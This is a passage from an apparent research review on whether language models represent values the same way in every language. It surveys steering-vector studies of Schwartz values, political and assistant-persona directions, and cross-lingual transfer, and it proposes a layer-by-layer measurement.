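Choosing a speaker is closer to a value judgment than naming a snack, because people disagree about whether someone's background should count. Floro and Benedetto take no position on whether it should. Their result shows that a model can encode a cultural association that has little influence on its answer, and that heads in the first half of the network affect how much influence it has. They tested only English prompts, so it is unknown whether the language of the question changes what these heads do.

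## Whether values are represented the same way in every language

Researchers studying values rather than cultural knowledge usually look for a direction in a model's internal states along which a value, such as concern for tradition, increases. The direction itself could differ between two languages, or the model's position along it could differ when it answers. Either difference could lead to different verdicts, but nearly all the research is about the direction.

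### Extracting a value direction

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that occur across cultures: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each value. They had models answer 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots, then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers by whether they expressed a given value. For example, advice to raise one's salary by gaining certificates and seeking promotion counted as expressing achievement, while advice to stop measuring one's worth by productivity did not.

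At each layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of an answer. They then computed the value vector as an ordinary steering vector, subtracting the mean for answers that didn't express the value from the mean for those that did. They did this once with no special instruction, to capture the values a model shows by itself, and once with a system prompt telling it to prioritise the value. The two vectors for each value overlap but differ. The instruction adds a similar component for all ten values, and steering a model along this shared component made it follow unrelated instructions more readily. The unprompted vectors are therefore the better guide to a model's own values.

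Even an unprompted vector may capture more than a value. Whether an answer expresses achievement depends heavily on the question, so the achievement vector could partly represent the topic of careers. Some evidence suggests that the vectors capture more than topic. On a benchmark of unethical behaviour, the unprompted power vector raised a Qwen model's power-seeking score by 6.6 percent, and the benevolence vector lowered it by 3.2 percent.

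Han and colleagues also looked for value neurons, the MLP neurons that write in these directions. They projected each neuron's output vector onto the plane spanned by the prompted and unprompted vectors, and kept the 15 percent with the largest projections. A neuron counts as shared if its projection lies within 30 degrees of the axis common to both vectors. However, when the researchers had a language model describe what the selected neurons respond to, only 5 to 9 percent had a recognisable connection to values, depending on how strict the selection was.

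### English vectors in other languages

To test transfer, the researchers added vectors from English answers to the residual stream while models filled in Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages. The table shows the average rise in the score for the targeted value, on a six-point scale:

| Model and vector | Strength | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
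| Qwen2.5-7B, unprompted | 4 | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4 | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprompted | 2 | +1.22 | +1.20 | +1.14 | +1.52 | +0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprompted | 4 | +1.54 | −0.29 | +0.91 | +1.91 | −0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, unprompted | 2 | +0.80 | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.04 | −1.61 |

In the larger Qwen model, the English vectors worked in every language. They mostly worked best in the middle layers, 12 to 15 of 28. Amplifying the shared value neurons found in English also raised scores, by 0.91 in Chinese and 1.50 in Korean.

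Transfer was limited in the other two models. At the higher strength, Llama's questionnaire scores fell in Chinese and Korean, but when it answered the same questions in its own words, it expressed the targeted value more strongly in both languages. The higher strength may have disrupted its use of the answer scale without reversing the value. The smallest model's failure looks more serious, because its free answers in Chinese and Spanish hardly changed either. This fits the evidence that larger models share more between languages, though two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend.

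The table shows changes from each language's own starting score, so the larger gains in Spanish and French could simply mean that the model started lower in those languages. Across several models, Han and colleagues found that a value rises less when its score is already high, with a correlation of −0.66 for the unprompted vectors. The larger gains therefore don't show that the English vectors fit Spanish and French better than English.

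### Value, political and personality directions

Interest in this question predates these vectors. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, studied seven concepts, including fairness, deontology and toxicity, in 16 languages. They computed a vector for each concept from pairs of texts, one on each side of the concept, and tested it on new pairs. With $r_+$ and $r_-$ as the internal states for the two texts, the vector $v$ succeeds if

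$$v \cdot (r_+ - r_-) > 0$$

The largest BLOOMZ model scored above 81 percent in 10 of the 12 test languages that were in its training data, where guessing would score 50 percent. Vectors for the same concept were most alike across languages in the middle layers. They also tended to transfer better from languages with much training text to those with little than the reverse.

In the smallest Llama-2 chat model, the English vectors differed somewhat from those for other languages, which were more alike. When Xu and colleagues compared only language pairs with similar amounts of training text, the similarity of two languages' vectors had a correlation of 0.77 with whether the languages belong to the same family. Without that restriction, the correlation was −0.04.

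They machine-translated all the texts from English and kept the same labels, so their test assumes that the right answer is the same in every language. They left cultural differences in values to later work, but suggested that the errors an English vector makes in another language might reveal such differences.

A later study, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), computed political directions in Llama-3.1-8B from English texts labelled liberal or conservative. The direction at each attention head was the difference between the head's average outputs for the two groups of texts. Adding these differences at 256 heads shifted the model's answers to a political questionnaire in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but it also made many answers unusable. In Turkish, the average number of unusable answers on the 62-item test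 rose from 0.6 to 32.8 at one setting, so the shift there is hard to interpret.

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) doubt that political directions are comparable across languages. They first rotate the states for each language to line up with the English ones, then steer with a single direction. In two 7-billion-parameter models, this reduced political leanings more evenly than separate vectors for each language did. But that comparison doesn't show how well an English vector would have worked without the rotation. Nadeem and colleagues also acknowledge that using English as the reference may carry English political categories into the other languages.

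The most detailed comparison of directions concerns personality. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted an "assistant axis" from Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. This axis is the direction from states in which the model plays a character, such as a soldier or a doctor, to its default state as a helpful assistant. Cosine similarity to the English axis (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese and 0.38 for Swahili. Similarity was generally lower for languages with less text on the web.

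Noisy measurement can't explain the Swahili result. Two separate extractions had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili. If the true directions were identical and the noise independent, the similarity between the two languages should be about

$$\sqrt{0.97 \times 0.89} \approx 0.93$$

and it was less than half that. Translation could still play a part, because nobody checked the machine-translated prompts.

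These figures help reconcile the successful transfers with the doubts about comparability. If an experimenter pushes a model by an amount $\alpha$ along the English axis, the push along another language's own axis is $\alpha \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two axes. That is 91 percent of the push for Spanish and 38 percent for Swahili. An English vector can therefore work in a language whose own direction is quite different, though more of the push goes in other directions. Yoo and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kim and Kang, in which vectors for an "evil" persona transferred better from languages with more training text to those with less than the reverse. Xu's group found the same asymmetry for value concepts.

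### When one value moves another

In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism side by side and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Han and colleagues partly recovered this circle from the axes that prompted and unprompted values share.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tested whether they could move one value without disturbing another. They used the two axes on which the World Values Survey places countries. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival, which puts security first, to self-expression. They turned survey questions into dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. If $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the scores of the letters for the two options, the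 model's position is

$$P = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

where the plus sign marks the secular or self-expressive option. Reading the scores avoids a problem with direct survey questions, which some models refuse or answer with a neutral number.

The researchers then steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters along one axis and measured the movement on both:

$$E = \frac{|\text{movement on the other axis}|}{|\text{movement on the intended axis}|}$$

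$E$ averaged 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, where 0 would mean the axes are independent. Adding a detailed description of a country's values to the prompt reduced $E$ to 0.53 in Llama but made less difference in the other two.

Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated across countries in the human data, at 0.47. The choice of questions probably contributes to this correlation. Attitudes to abortion belong to the first axis and attitudes to homosexuality to the second, and people who accept one often accept the other. The models' values may be more tightly coupled than people's, but we can't tell by comparing these results, because a ratio of movements and a correlation are different measures.

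The scenarios were in English. A model could use the same directions for two values in Chinese but couple them differently. Pushing it towards tradition, for example, might then affect its view of security more in one language than in the other. Comparing the directions one value at a time could miss this difference.

### The same direction from different starting points

Transfer can succeed even when a model's values differ between languages, as the earlier toy example shows. In the core-difference model, the score in favour of condemning the parents was 0.9 in English and −0.6 in Chinese, so the model started with opposite verdicts. If a steering vector adds 1 to both scores, the probability of condemning them rises from 71 to 87 percent in English and from 35 to 60 percent in Chinese. The vector works in both languages, with a larger effect in Chinese.

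The late-output model would respond the same way. Its core score rises from 0.4 to 1.4 in both languages, and the offsets of +0.5 and −1.0 again bring the totals to 1.9 and 0.4. Transfer of a steering vector is therefore compatible with both accounts and can't show where a difference in verdicts arises.

The usual ways of extracting a direction also remove information about the starting point. Suppose the states for two opposed texts in language $\ell$ are $m_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}v$ and $m_\ell - \tfrac{1}{2}v$, where the midpoint $m_\ell$ is the starting point for that language. Subtracting the second from the first gives $v$, whatever $m_\ell$ is. If the Chinese midpoint lay much further towards loyalty than the English one, the vectors extracted from the two languages would still be identical.

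Gurgurov and colleagues' results show that a model can share a political direction across languages and still take different positions in each. English political vectors shifted Llama-3.1-8B's answers in four other languages. Yet without steering, its positions on the social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, differed significantly in 19 of 91 language pairs. In Aya-Expanse-32B, 53 pairs differed. Gurgurov and colleagues think larger models may develop finer distinctions between languages in how they represent politics. But the larger Aya model's positions were also closer together than the smaller one's. Its answers may instead have varied less with the wording of the prompt, which would make small differences easier to detect.

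### Training values in one language

If languages share a value direction, training a model's values in one language should affect its values in the others. Apart from the findings on English safety training, the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, studied cultural knowledge rather than values. They continued training models on text in a new language and traced what the models learned about four non-English-speaking cultures. Transfer went in both directions between some languages, but they describe the overall pattern as asymmetric.

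Even if training in one language carried over fully to another, the gap between their scores could remain. If preference training in English added 0.5 to the toy model's score in both languages, the English score would become 1.4 and the Chinese score −0.1, and the gap would still be 1.5. If only 62 percent of the change carried over to Chinese, matching the similarity that Yoo and colleagues found for the assistant axis, the Chinese score would rise by 0.31 and the gap would widen to 1.69. An experiment on carry-over therefore has to report each language's score before and after training, not just the change.

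### Measuring the position itself

Yoo and colleagues come closest to measuring a position inside a model. They projected Qwen's default state in each language onto the English assistant axis and averaged the result over layers 46 to 53 of 64. The default state was generally further from the assistant end in languages with less text on the web. A language's axis can differ from the English one without its default state being far from the English assistant end. The Chinese axis differed more from the English one than that of any other widely used language in the study, but the Chinese default state was closer to the English assistant end than that of any other non-English language.

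These projections need careful interpretation because the state also encodes the language of the text. If the component for Swahili points slightly away from the English assistant axis, every Swahili text will score lower, whatever persona the model has adopted. The projections also measure how the model presents itself, and a model could be an equally helpful assistant in two languages but judge a family quarrel differently in each.

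Research on moral dilemmas has the opposite gap. Li and colleagues compared models' verdicts on matched English and Chinese stories but did not examine the models' internal states. *One Model, Many Morals* tracked how much moral wording appeared at each step of Qwen3.5-27B's written explanations, rather than at each layer of the model. Moral wording declined more sharply towards the end in Arabic, Spanish and especially Russian, so the languages differed most in the later steps.

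There seems to be no published study that measures a model's position on a value direction by layer and by language, using matched dilemmas. One could combine the two approaches. Let $h_\ell^{(j)}(x)$ be the state at layer $j$ after the model reads dilemma $x$ in language $\ell$, and $n_\ell^{(j)}$ its average state after neutral texts in that language, such as weather reports. The position on a direction $v^{(j)}$ that separates condemning from excusing is then

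$$p_\ell^{(j)}(x) = \frac{\left(h_\ell^{(j)}(x) - n_\ell^{(j)}\right) \cdot v^{(j)}}{\lVert v^{(j)} \rVert}$$

Subtracting the neutral average removes the part of the language marker shared by all texts in that language. On the late-output account, the English and Chinese positions should then stay close until the last layers, while on the core-difference account they should separate in the middle layers. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement with a direction from each language, because the English direction could miss part of what drives the verdict in Chinese. They would also have to change the position and check that the verdict changes with it.
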